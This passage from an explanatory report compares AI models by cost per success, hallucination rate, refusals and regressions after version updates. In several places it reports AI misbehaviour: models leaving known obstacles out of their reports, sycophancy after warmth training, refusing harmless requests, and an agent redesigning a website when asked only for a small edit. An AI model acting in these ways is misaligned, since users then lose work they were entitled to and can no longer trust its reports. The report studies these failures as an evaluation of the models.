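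Forecasts don't help much either. Bai and colleagues compared the agents' token use with programmers' estimates of how long each bug would take a person to fix. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. The models' predictions of their own token use never had a correlation above 0.39 with actual use, and all the models underestimated it. Anyone handing over a long job would therefore be wise to set a spending limit for each run as well as a monthly budget.

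### Paying for correct answers

Chen and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality, so a model could look cheap in their results while getting the answers wrong. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, put the two together. In July 2026, Moon gave three models the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark them. Moon divided each model's whole bill, including the cost of wrong answers, by the number of correct answers:

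| Model and effort setting | Correct answers | Average cost per call | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, set to high | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 |

Terra's correct answers cost less than an eighth as much as Fable's. But Fable made no mistakes, and whether that is worth the money depends on what a mistake costs. Call the cost of a wrong answer *L*. If a call costs *c* and is right with probability *p*, the average total cost of relying on the answer is *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Setting the totals for the two models equal gives the break-even point:

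*L* = (difference in cost) / (difference in accuracy) = ($0.2158 − $0.0232) / (1 − 28/30) ≈ $2.89.

Fable is worth its higher price only if a wrong answer costs more than about $2.90. Terra is the better choice for someone solving puzzles for fun, but Fable is easily worth the extra 19 cents to an engineer who would lose an afternoon to a wrong figure.

The $2.90 break-even depends on Terra having missed two problems. If it had missed one, the break-even would have been $5.78, and if it had missed three, $1.93. Moon's 95% intervals put Terra's accuracy between 78% and 99% and Fable's between 88% and 100%. These intervals overlap, so the two models may be equally accurate on problems of this kind, in which case Fable would never be worth its price. The result also covers only contest mathematics, on which all these models do very well. The same method can be used for other work, but it would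 probably give a different break-even.

### What extra effort buys

Moon designed the study mainly to see what happens when a buyer changes only the effort setting. Sonnet 5 answered each problem five times with effort explicitly set to high and five times with no setting. Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default, so the two requests should have been equivalent, but the explicit ones cost 1 cent more per call, with an interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy, but could not rule out a gain of up to 4.7 percentage points. The explicit request always went first, which may have contributed to the difference in cost.

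One problem in the set shows that long reasoning can be worth paying for. The five calls with effort set to high cost between 0.06 and 39 cents each, and only the 39-cent call gave the correct answer.

Tu and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared two settings that really do differ. Their benchmark describes a real laboratory experiment, such as a chemical reaction tried with 13 different additives, and an agent has up to eight hours to rank the candidates by the result it expects. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the measured order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random ones average 0. GPT-6 Astra did 100 of these tasks at medium effort and again at maximum:

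| | Medium effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.431 | 0.409 |
| Average cost per task | $9.59 | $65.91 |
| Average time per task | 0.46 hours | 2.90 hours |

On the same task, maximum effort cost a median of 5.3 times as much as medium effort and took 4.8 times as long, but scored no higher. Medium effort's slight lead could be chance, but the 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031 from the extra spending. Each setting had only one run per task. The researchers chose most of the tasks partly by how hard GPT-6 Astra found them, so the result may not apply to easier work.

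A possible reason, judging from the run records, is that agents with time to spare often ran elaborate simulations of something that did not determine the experiment's outcome. Across all the models, revising a complete ranking made it worse about as often as better, and Astra's revisions at maximum effort made its rankings slightly worse on balance. Longer calculation does not help much if the agent is calculating the wrong thing, but it should help more where a model can verify each step, as in a proof or a program with good tests.

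Other studies also find that more reasoning stops improving results after a certain point. In *The Token Tax*, larger reasoning budgets for three small models raised the cost of data-science work by over 110%, with hardly any gain in quality. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each bug by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Their result is weaker evidence about effort settings than the Astra comparison, because an agent that gets stuck will cost a lot at any setting.

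Extra effort can still help. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher on the Artificial Analysis index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues found that tasks differ in how much reasoning a model needs before extra tokens start to help. They raised scores by up to 24 points over an equal split by moving tokens from questions the model was unlikely to solve to questions within its reach. A sensible user would start at a middle setting and go higher only for kinds of work where a trial shows it helps.

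### Cost per success

Moon's cost per correct answer is an example of cost per success, which is total spending on all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for one model and one problem. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, then

cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*.

The division by *R* accounts for retries. The user pays for one attempt, and if it fails, with probability 1 − *R*, they have to start again. The expected number of attempts, *N*, therefore satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *R*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*R*. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average.

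When *R* is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite, which is correct for a task that a model cannot or will not do. In the tests by Tu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score on the tasks it completed, at $24 per task, but Anthropic's filter for biological risk stopped it on 56 of the 100 tasks. A low price per attempt doesn't help a chemist whose experiment is among those 56.

### When someone has to check the work

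A failed attempt costs more than its tokens if a person has to check the result. Suppose model X costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model Y costs $1.00 and succeeds 90% of the time. Checking an attempt costs nothing if a program does it, or $5 if a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on it.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 1.67 | 1.11 |
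| Cost per success, free check | $0.10 / 0.6 = $0.17 | $1.00 / 0.9 = $1.11 |
| Cost per success, $5 check | $5.10 / 0.6 = $8.50 | $6.00 / 0.9 = $6.67 |

X is much better value when checking is free, but Y becomes better value once a human check of each attempt costs more than $1.70, or a little under two minutes of the checker's time. For most office work, reading a document carefully takes longer than that, so Y, the more expensive model, will often be cheaper overall.

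If nobody checks the work, the cost per success is the same as with a free check, but the failures are delivered along with the good work. Out of 100 jobs, X delivers 40 bad ones and Y delivers 10. Y costs $90 more and prevents 30 failures, so it is worth the money if a failure does more than $3 of damage. This is the same calculation as for Terra and Fable.

The figures with checking assume that each retry is independent and has the same chance of success as the attempt before. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retrying costs more than the average success rate suggests. Suppose X succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 30% of the time on the rest. It still succeeds on 60% of first attempts overall, but finishing a task now takes 2.2 attempts on average, and the cost with a $5 check rises from $8.50 to $11.33.

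Some tasks fail however often the user retries them. In Moon's test, Sonnet 5 at its default setting gave a wrong answer to one problem on all five calls. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 14.3% of their test requests, all eight models failed, so any money spent on retrying those requests was wasted. Failures can also cost more than successes. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the bugs that every model failed to fix than on the ones that every model fixed, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents have no reliable way of recognising a hopeless task. Limiting retries saves money with any model, but more with one like Kimi-K2.

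The calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure and never rejects good work. If the checker misses one failure in five, nearly 12% of the work accepted from X is wrong, compared with about 2% from Y. Counting only the cost of tokens and checks would then make X look cheaper than it is, because some of the work counted as successful contains mistakes that somebody will find later.

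### Waiting time

Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* points out that more tokens usually mean a longer wait as well as a larger bill. On the first 20 problems in Moon's test, the median wait was 7.8 seconds for Terra and 17.8 for Fable. If the user sits waiting and their time is worth $60 an hour, the extra ten seconds cost about 17 cents, which nearly doubles the 19-cent difference in price.

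The average doesn't show the longest waits. Fable's slowest answer took 483 seconds, or about eight minutes, which would cost the same person $8. That wait doesn't matter for a job that runs overnight, but for a customer on the telephone it is as bad as no answer. A user who can put a price on time can add the price of the wait to the cost of each attempt before dividing by the success rate. A user with a fixed deadline should first drop the models that miss it too often and then compare the cost of the rest.

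Retries also add to the wait. Model X needs more attempts than Y, and if the attempts run one after another, a cheap model that answers quickly may still finish later. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait, but the user pays for any that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to track what it cost to reach given scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost 10 to 20 cents in a year for the same quality.

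Better algorithms account for a large part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that they bring an improvement of about 3 times per year, after isolating open-weight models, where competition should affect the estimate less, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on the same line of work and puts the contribution of hardware at about 1.3 times per year. Together, algorithms and hardware explain a fall of roughly 4 times per year, and competition between developers probably explains much of the rest. These estimates are uncertain, and for one set of science questions, the 90% interval for the algorithmic part runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times per year.

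List prices have fallen more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into price tiers and estimated that the price per token halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier, which correspond to falls of 47% and 36% per year. Prices in the top tier showed no clear trend. This is less informative than it looks, because Du defined the top tier as models priced above $5 per million input tokens, so a model that became much cheaper would have dropped out of it.

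The faster fall that Gundlach and colleagues found is compatible with Du's figures, because a user can reach last year's quality by moving to a cheaper model. Customers of GPT-6 Astra could do so within about three months by switching to the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. But the 5-to-10-fold figure may be somewhat too high for ordinary work if developers train small models to do well on well-known tests.

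Many customers also pay more each year because they always buy the newest model, even though the work they did last year gets steadily cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of running the leading models was rising 3- to 18-fold per year, as models grew and used more reasoning.

Human checking does not get cheaper nearly as fast as tokens do. If the token prices of models X and Y both fell by 90% and a check still cost $5, X would cost $8.35 per success and Y $5.67. Y's advantage would grow from $1.83 to $2.68, even though the gap between their token prices would also have shrunk by 90%.

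## Behavioural fit: how a model acts with the ability it has

How much checking a piece of work needs depends partly on how the model behaved while doing it. The user has less to review if the model changed only what it was asked to change, and doesn't have to search for an unfinished step if the model reported it. Such behaviour is harder to score than answers to maths problems, because the best way to act often depends on who is asking. Researchers therefore test different aspects of behaviour separately, and each test leaves something out.

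### What the tests observe

Instruction following is easiest to test when a program can check the result. IFBench, a benchmark listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses 58 kinds of requirement on the form of an answer, all meant to be unfamiliar to the models. A program can check the number of paragraphs or the absence of a forbidden word, but not whether an explanation requested "for my grandmother" would make sense to her.

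Staying within the scope of a request is harder to check. AutomationBench-AA penalises models for breaking what should be left alone, but only when the test's designers foresaw the damage. A similar test would miss the two paragraphs added for the tenant who wanted only a spelling check, unless someone had written a rule against new paragraphs.

A model also has to decide whether to question a request or make an assumption and carry on. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) describes an extreme test of this, BullshitBench, a set of about 155 nonsensical questions. Another model grades whether each answer challenges the premise. One question is how much of the variation in a team's release schedule comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. Anthropic's Sonnet replied that nobody could meaningfully measure this. Google's Gemini objected at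 first, then argued that both were good indicators of a team's engineering culture. The newest Claude models rejected nonsense most often, while the GPT and Gemini models went along with it about half the time. But a model that challenged every question would get a perfect score and be very frustrating to use. Real requests are also more often incomplete than absurd, and the best response to an incomplete request may be a short question or a sensible guess.

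Length and tone are easy to measure but hard to grade. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench covers them with 30 personality traits scored by judges and 21 measured characteristics of how a model communicates. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model as the judge to compare 18 models and found that their core reasoning was becoming much alike, while traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) still varied widely. It also sorted the models by an equivalent of the Myers-Briggs personality types, which is less convincing because a scheme for classifying people may not describe models. A buyer can learn from profiles like these that one model is chattier than another, but not how chatty a model should be. Clarity is also hard to grade, because it depends on what the reader already knows.

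To test for needless refusals, researchers ask the model harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen program, and count how often it declines. The count does not distinguish a flat refusal from a reply that explains the difficulty and offers something useful instead. A low count is good only if the model still declines dangerous requests, which researchers must check with a second test.

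Admitting failure is the hardest of these behaviours to test, because the tester has to know about the failure already. OpenAI used a test of this kind to find that the GPT-6.2 models more often leave known obstacles out of their reports. Testers can also check finished work for invented material. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a document that meets every requirement still scores zero if it contains a serious fabrication. Neither method finds problems that the testers also missed. Admitting ignorance is easier to test, since anyone can ask a question whose answer they know.

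### The hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include law, health, business and software. A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, give a partial answer or decline to answer. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

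Artificial Analysis (2025), which introduced the test, counts guesses separately because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and take nothing off for a wrong answer. A model trained to do well on them therefore learns to attempt every question.

Artificial Analysis reported these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
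| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Each company names its own effort settings, so "high" and "maximum" may not mean the same thing across companies. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Astra and Carbon.

The 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false, because the calculation leaves out every question that Astra got right. To see how many false answers a user would receive, one also needs the accuracy, *a*, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. If *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer is *h*(1 − *a*). Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores the rest, so it should equal *a* − *h*(1 − *a*). With any two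 of these figures, one can work out the third. For every 100 questions, three leading models come out roughly as follows:

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

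(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gives the most right answers but has the worst net score of the three. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does to the user. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful when 68 − 22*k* = 58.6 − 4.6*k*, which gives *k* ≈ 0.54. So Carbon is better for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good, which surely includes a pharmacist looking up a dose. Someone writing a pub quiz, who will check every answer anyway, might prefer Fable.

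Accuracy and the hallucination rate can change separately because accuracy depends on the facts a model has learned, while the hallucination rate depends on how it responds when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy of 56% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, though it answered no more of them correctly.

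The rate can also change when the number of wrong answers stays the same. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If a later version correctly answers 30 of the 40 questions that the first one declined, and nothing else changes, its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. The later version is better, but its rate is higher. A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the rest. The lowest rate on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. For most purposes, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is more useful than the rate, though the rate gets more attention.

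Companies also use the name "hallucination rate" for other measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that, on launch day, the company changed the model's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Readers can't meaningfully compare the 2% with Artificial Analysis's 59% for the later Astra unless they know what OpenAI counted as a hallucination and what total it divided by.

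AA-Omniscience is a good test of recall. Memorised questions do not seem to distort it, since 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones. It has also recorded real progress. In November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leaders now give several times as many right answers as wrong ones, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. But the test covers only recall. A model that declines to name the year of a treaty when it is unsure may still invent a figure in a long market report, where declining would leave a gap in a table.

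### Training for one quality can change another

Training a model to be better in one way can unintentionally make it worse in another. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems with added requirements that a program could check, such as a limit on the length of the answer. Even the best model tested met all the requirements only about half the time. Training that improved a model's reasoning often made it worse at following instructions, and the problem grew as the model wrote more. Repeating the instructions near the end of the reasoning helped the models follow them but made them solve fewer problems. One plausible explanation is that an instruction has less influence when thousands of words of reasoning come after it.

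In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to give warmer replies and compared them with the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. They did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so they had not simply lost knowledge. Models trained to be cold did not lose accuracy in the same way, so the cause was the warmth and not the extra training.

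Both experiments used models that are well out of date, and neither shows that the trade-off is unavoidable. The training for the warm models rewarded only warmth, but a developer could reward accuracy as well, and the large companies presumably try to.

More recent evidence points the same way but is weaker. Gostev found that raising reasoning effort sometimes made a model worse at rejecting nonsense, and suspects that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving problems and too little for noticing when a problem should not be solved. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, have a similar theory about why OpenAI's newest models are unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, combined with poor example answers for the model to imitate.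 These are guesses by people outside the companies. Testing them would require training the same model in two ways, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and only a few companies can afford to do that with a leading model.

### More refusals at the same benchmark score

*When Better Means Less*, a February 2026 preprint, reported that newer models refused more harmless requests although their benchmark scores had not changed. It compared chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI was about to retire, with gpt-5.1-chat and gpt-5.2-chat, the replacements OpenAI was directing users to. Across the generations, refusals on a set of 60 questions rose from 4.0% to 17.7% when a program scored the answers. They rose from 15.2% to 42.8% when five language models graded the answers by a stricter standard that also counted borderline refusals.

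The direction of the change is fairly convincing, because judges from four providers agreed on it. Its size is much less certain. Results from the two scoring methods differ by a factor of two to four, and questions designed to provoke false refusals are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet one. The first comparison also rests on 527 responses to only 60 questions, or nearly nine per question. Responses to the same question are not fully independent evidence, so the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

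The claim about benchmarks is weaker still. The study calls the scores statistically identical, but a difference of the size it found would turn up by chance about one time in seven even if the models were equally good. With no more than 41 questions, a test can easily miss a real difference. At least one author is affiliated with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which is another reason to want an independent replication. The study is evidence that refusals can rise unnoticed between versions, but it doesn't cover GPT-6 or any of the later models, so it doesn't show whether today's models refuse too much.

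It also found changes that users might welcome. The newer models kept better track of long conversations and used far fewer exclamation marks, 33 times fewer in one comparison.

Refusals can also come from outside the model. Many companies run a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks requests or replies it judges dangerous. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra's classifiers are weaker than GPT-6 Astra's, but that the model itself now declines some tasks the old classifiers blocked, so users still get no help with them. In early November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, judged Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, and gave it as an example of how much classifiers affect a specialist's choice of model. It ranked only fourth overall on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* benchmark, behind Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6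 Astra.

### Opposite verdicts on the same model

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on GDPx, a test of professional work, while the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. But many reviewers complained that Astra misread what they wanted. Mowshowitz called the model "pretty misaligned" and took the score as a sign that tests of alignment are not very good.

The score has weaknesses. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including alignment. That is an average of about 19 tasks per field, so Astra's lead may depend on five or six tasks. Safety classifiers sometimes interfere in this field too, and when one stops a model, the result doesn't show how the model would have behaved. Even Astra earned well under half of the available credit.

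But the score and the complaints can both be right, because they concern different behaviour. Much of Astra's gain came from asking permission and protecting personal data. If an insurance company's agent must wait for approval before it pays a claim, it has a clear limit to respect. If a shop owner asks a model to change the phone number on the shop's website and the model redesigns the whole site, it has broken no rule. It needed to infer from the size of the request that the owner wanted a small change. A model that asks before acting has less need to infer what people want, so good marks for asking do not show that it infers well.

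Kan and colleagues, who run GDPx, also see no contradiction in ranking Astra first overall while agreeing that OpenAI's newest models are "extremely unpleasant to work with". They argue that most reviewers don't set problems hard enough to reveal the best models' strengths, and so report how pleasant a model is instead. That may explain why the reviews and the overall ranking disagree, but it doesn't answer the complaint about intent, since a model wastes more of its user's time by misunderstanding a hard assignment than an easy one.

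### Faults and preferences

Hardly any user wants a model to invent a source and present it as real, or to report that a job is finished when it is not. Even novelists, who want invention, don't want to be deceived about which parts are invented. Users disagree about other behaviour. A surgeon between operations may want a two-line answer where a student wants two pages, and a reply that comforts one person will irritate another. They disagree most about initiative, because a model that fixes an extra bug unasked can save its user an hour or add an hour of review.

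It makes sense to rank models by how often they fabricate, because a lower rate is better. A higher warmth score means only that a model is warmer, so it belongs in a description of the model, where users can look for what suits them. *When Better Means Less* blurs this distinction by counting both the loss of exclamation marks and the rise in false refusals as part of the same "alignment tax", although many people would welcome fewer exclamation marks.

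Preferences are also easier to deal with. A user can often get shorter answers by asking for them once, in an instruction that applies to every conversation. The instruction "Do not make things up" is much less dependable, because a model that cannot distinguish its guesses from facts it has learned cannot follow it.

Whether guessing is a fault depends mostly on whether the user can tell that the answer is a guess. Artificial Analysis points out that an attempt that may not work is useful in programming, where the user can run the code and see whether it fails. A made-up fact gives the user no similar sign that it is wrong.

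Refusals are a different case because they can protect people other than the user. A model that explains how to defeat a particular lock would suit a burglar very well, but a model is right to refuse dangerous requests even though this makes it a worse fit for the user. Refusing a harmless request is a fault because nobody benefits.

### Is fit only the ability to understand people?

One could object that behavioural fit is part of capability rather than a separate quality. On this view, a model that fully understood what its user wanted, including the length, the tone and the parts to leave alone, would deliver it. Poor fit would then be a failure of understanding, which more intelligent models would fix.

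This argument has considerable merit. The model that redesigned the shop's website may have failed to grasp how small the job was. Admitting ignorance also takes skill, because a model has to recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have improved on Gemini 3 Pro in this skill. It declined many more questions and gave almost as many right answers, so it must have been able to tell fairly well which questions it would get wrong. But Gemini 3 Pro may have been able to tell too and guessed anyway, and the published scores are consistent with either explanation.

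But a model can understand a problem and still not act on that understanding. Gostev read the reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote while answering nonsense questions and found brief doubts about the premise, followed by many paragraphs of trying to solve the problem anyway. Sometimes the doubts came up again and the model still continued. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it included the doubts, and they did not change the model's behaviour. If only understanding were missing, more reasoning should have helped, but in some of his comparisons it made the results worse.

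The warmth experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the behaviour themselves. The warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but failed to use it. Refusals are the clearest case, since a model can understand a request and decline it for that reason.

A user can check whether a model has understood a request by asking it, before it starts work, to describe the task and what it will leave unchanged. If the description is wrong, the model has misunderstood, and a clearer request or a more capable model may help. If the description is right but the model then does something else, greater intelligence alone is unlikely to fix the problem. The fix depends on what the developer rewards in training, which may change with the next version, for better or worse.

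## Why an update can fail at tasks the old version did well

A new version of a model rarely succeeds at every task the old one did. Its average score rises as long as it starts succeeding at more tasks than it starts failing, but the new version is worse for someone who relies on the tasks it now fails.

### Negative flips

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 tasks right and the new one gets 85. Comparing them task by task might give this table, in which the fractions are averages over many sets of 100 tasks:

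| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 73.6 | 6.4 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 11.4 | 8.6 | 20 |
| **Total** | **85** | **15** | **100** |

The 6.4 tasks that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong are negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's successes that turn into failures:

P(new wrong | old right) = 6.4 / 80 = 8%.

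The new version also succeeds at 11.4 tasks that the old one failed, so the net improvement is 11.4 − 6.4 = 5 points. The flip rate can't be worked out from the two scores alone. The new version fails 15 tasks, and the old version could have succeeded at none of them, all of them or any number in between, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to nearly 19%.

For many users the losses matter more than the gains, because people learn what a model does well and mostly give it that kind of work. Someone who used the old version only for the 80 tasks it got right goes from 100% success to 92%, and won't see any of the 11.4 gains without retrying tasks they had given up on. If that person relies on ten of those 80 tasks and the flips are independent, the chance that the update breaks at least one of them is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

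An update can cause problems even on tasks that both versions fail, if the new version makes a different mistake. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues point out in *MUSCLE* (2024) that users develop ways of coping with a model's mistakes. A bookkeeper who knows that the old version gets sales tax wrong will check the tax, and may miss the new version's mistake in the dates.

### How many successes an update loses

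In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released between March 2022 and September 2023. They used four prompts to have each model label online comments and discussions among programmers as toxic or non-toxic. They treated every pair of an older and a newer model as an update, which gave 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. Accuracy fell in 47 of these (58.8%), and in 33 it fell by more than 5 points.

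This probably overstates how often a customer would have been worse off, because one poor model counts several times when it is paired with all the others. Also, only 41 of the 1,000 comments are toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would score 95.9%, higher than any of the models scored. Accuracy on that set mostly reflects how readily a model calls something toxic. One update raised accuracy on the comments by about 12 points on average and lowered it by about 17 points on the programmers' discussions, 43% of which are toxic. An update that only made the model less likely to call anything toxic would produce both changes.

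Echterhoff and colleagues found flips between right and wrong answers in small open-weight models that they had trained further for particular tasks. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 scored 72.7% and the Llama 2 of the same size scored 72.9%. But 10.3% of all the questions had gone from right to wrong, and slightly more had gone from wrong to right. Llama 2 therefore got wrong about 14% of the questions that Llama 1 had got right.

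The most detailed recent figures come from Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They examined five updates within families of open-weight models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters and released between December 2023 and April 2025. The table gives the negative flip rate on four of their six benchmarks, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

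| Update | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
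| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Llama's results on school maths problems are similar to the worked example. Llama 3 solved 1,047 of the 1,319 problems. Llama 3.1 scored 4.8 points higher overall but failed 85 of the problems Llama 3 had solved.

Luck explains part of the high rates in the knowledge column. The models had to answer at once, without reasoning, and the old versions got only about 28% to 42% of the questions right. Some of those correct answers were guesses, which a new version would repeat only by chance. A correct answer to a maths problem is seldom a guess, so the low rates for Qwen on GSM8K are better evidence of what an update loses.

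These models are much smaller than the ones most people pay for. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) included commercial models, though only cheaper ones such as Gemini Flash and GPT mini, alongside open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model graded how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the model.

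Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of all the grades from right to wrong, or about one in twenty of those that had been right. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini did the same to 28% of the grades, which is about half of the old model's successes. (The paper describes these rates as shares of the correct grades, but its figures only add up if they are shares of all grades.)

On the 2020 queries, the share of GPT-5 mini's grades that exactly matched human grades fell from 60% to 39%, but the correlation between its grades and the human ones barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.544. It still put the passages in much the same order but used the scale differently, so its understanding of search results probably declined less than its exact matches did. On the 2019 queries, the correlation fell somewhat more, from 0.609 to 0.557. With a different prompt, which made the model work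 through a list of questions about each passage, the same update slightly increased exact matches.

### Was GPT-4 getting worse?

People confused a change of behaviour with a loss of capability on a much larger scale in 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the decline. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including identifying whether a number is prime. On that task, the March version was nearly always right and the June version was nearly always wrong.

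But every number in that first test was prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) tested 500 composite numbers instead, and this time the June version scored higher. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The March version listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

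Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composite numbers to a revised version of their study. Its figures give these rates of correct answers for GPT-4:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |

GPT-4 would seem to have become far worse if tested only on primes, and almost perfect if tested only on composites.

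The overall score still fell by 33 points, so the choice of numbers does not fully explain the drop. The revised test drew its composites at random, so they included easy ones such as even numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30, and all the versions did equally badly on the rest. The June version had also stopped showing its work. Although the prompt told the model to think step by step, the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4, the length of "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its lead came from writing out steps.

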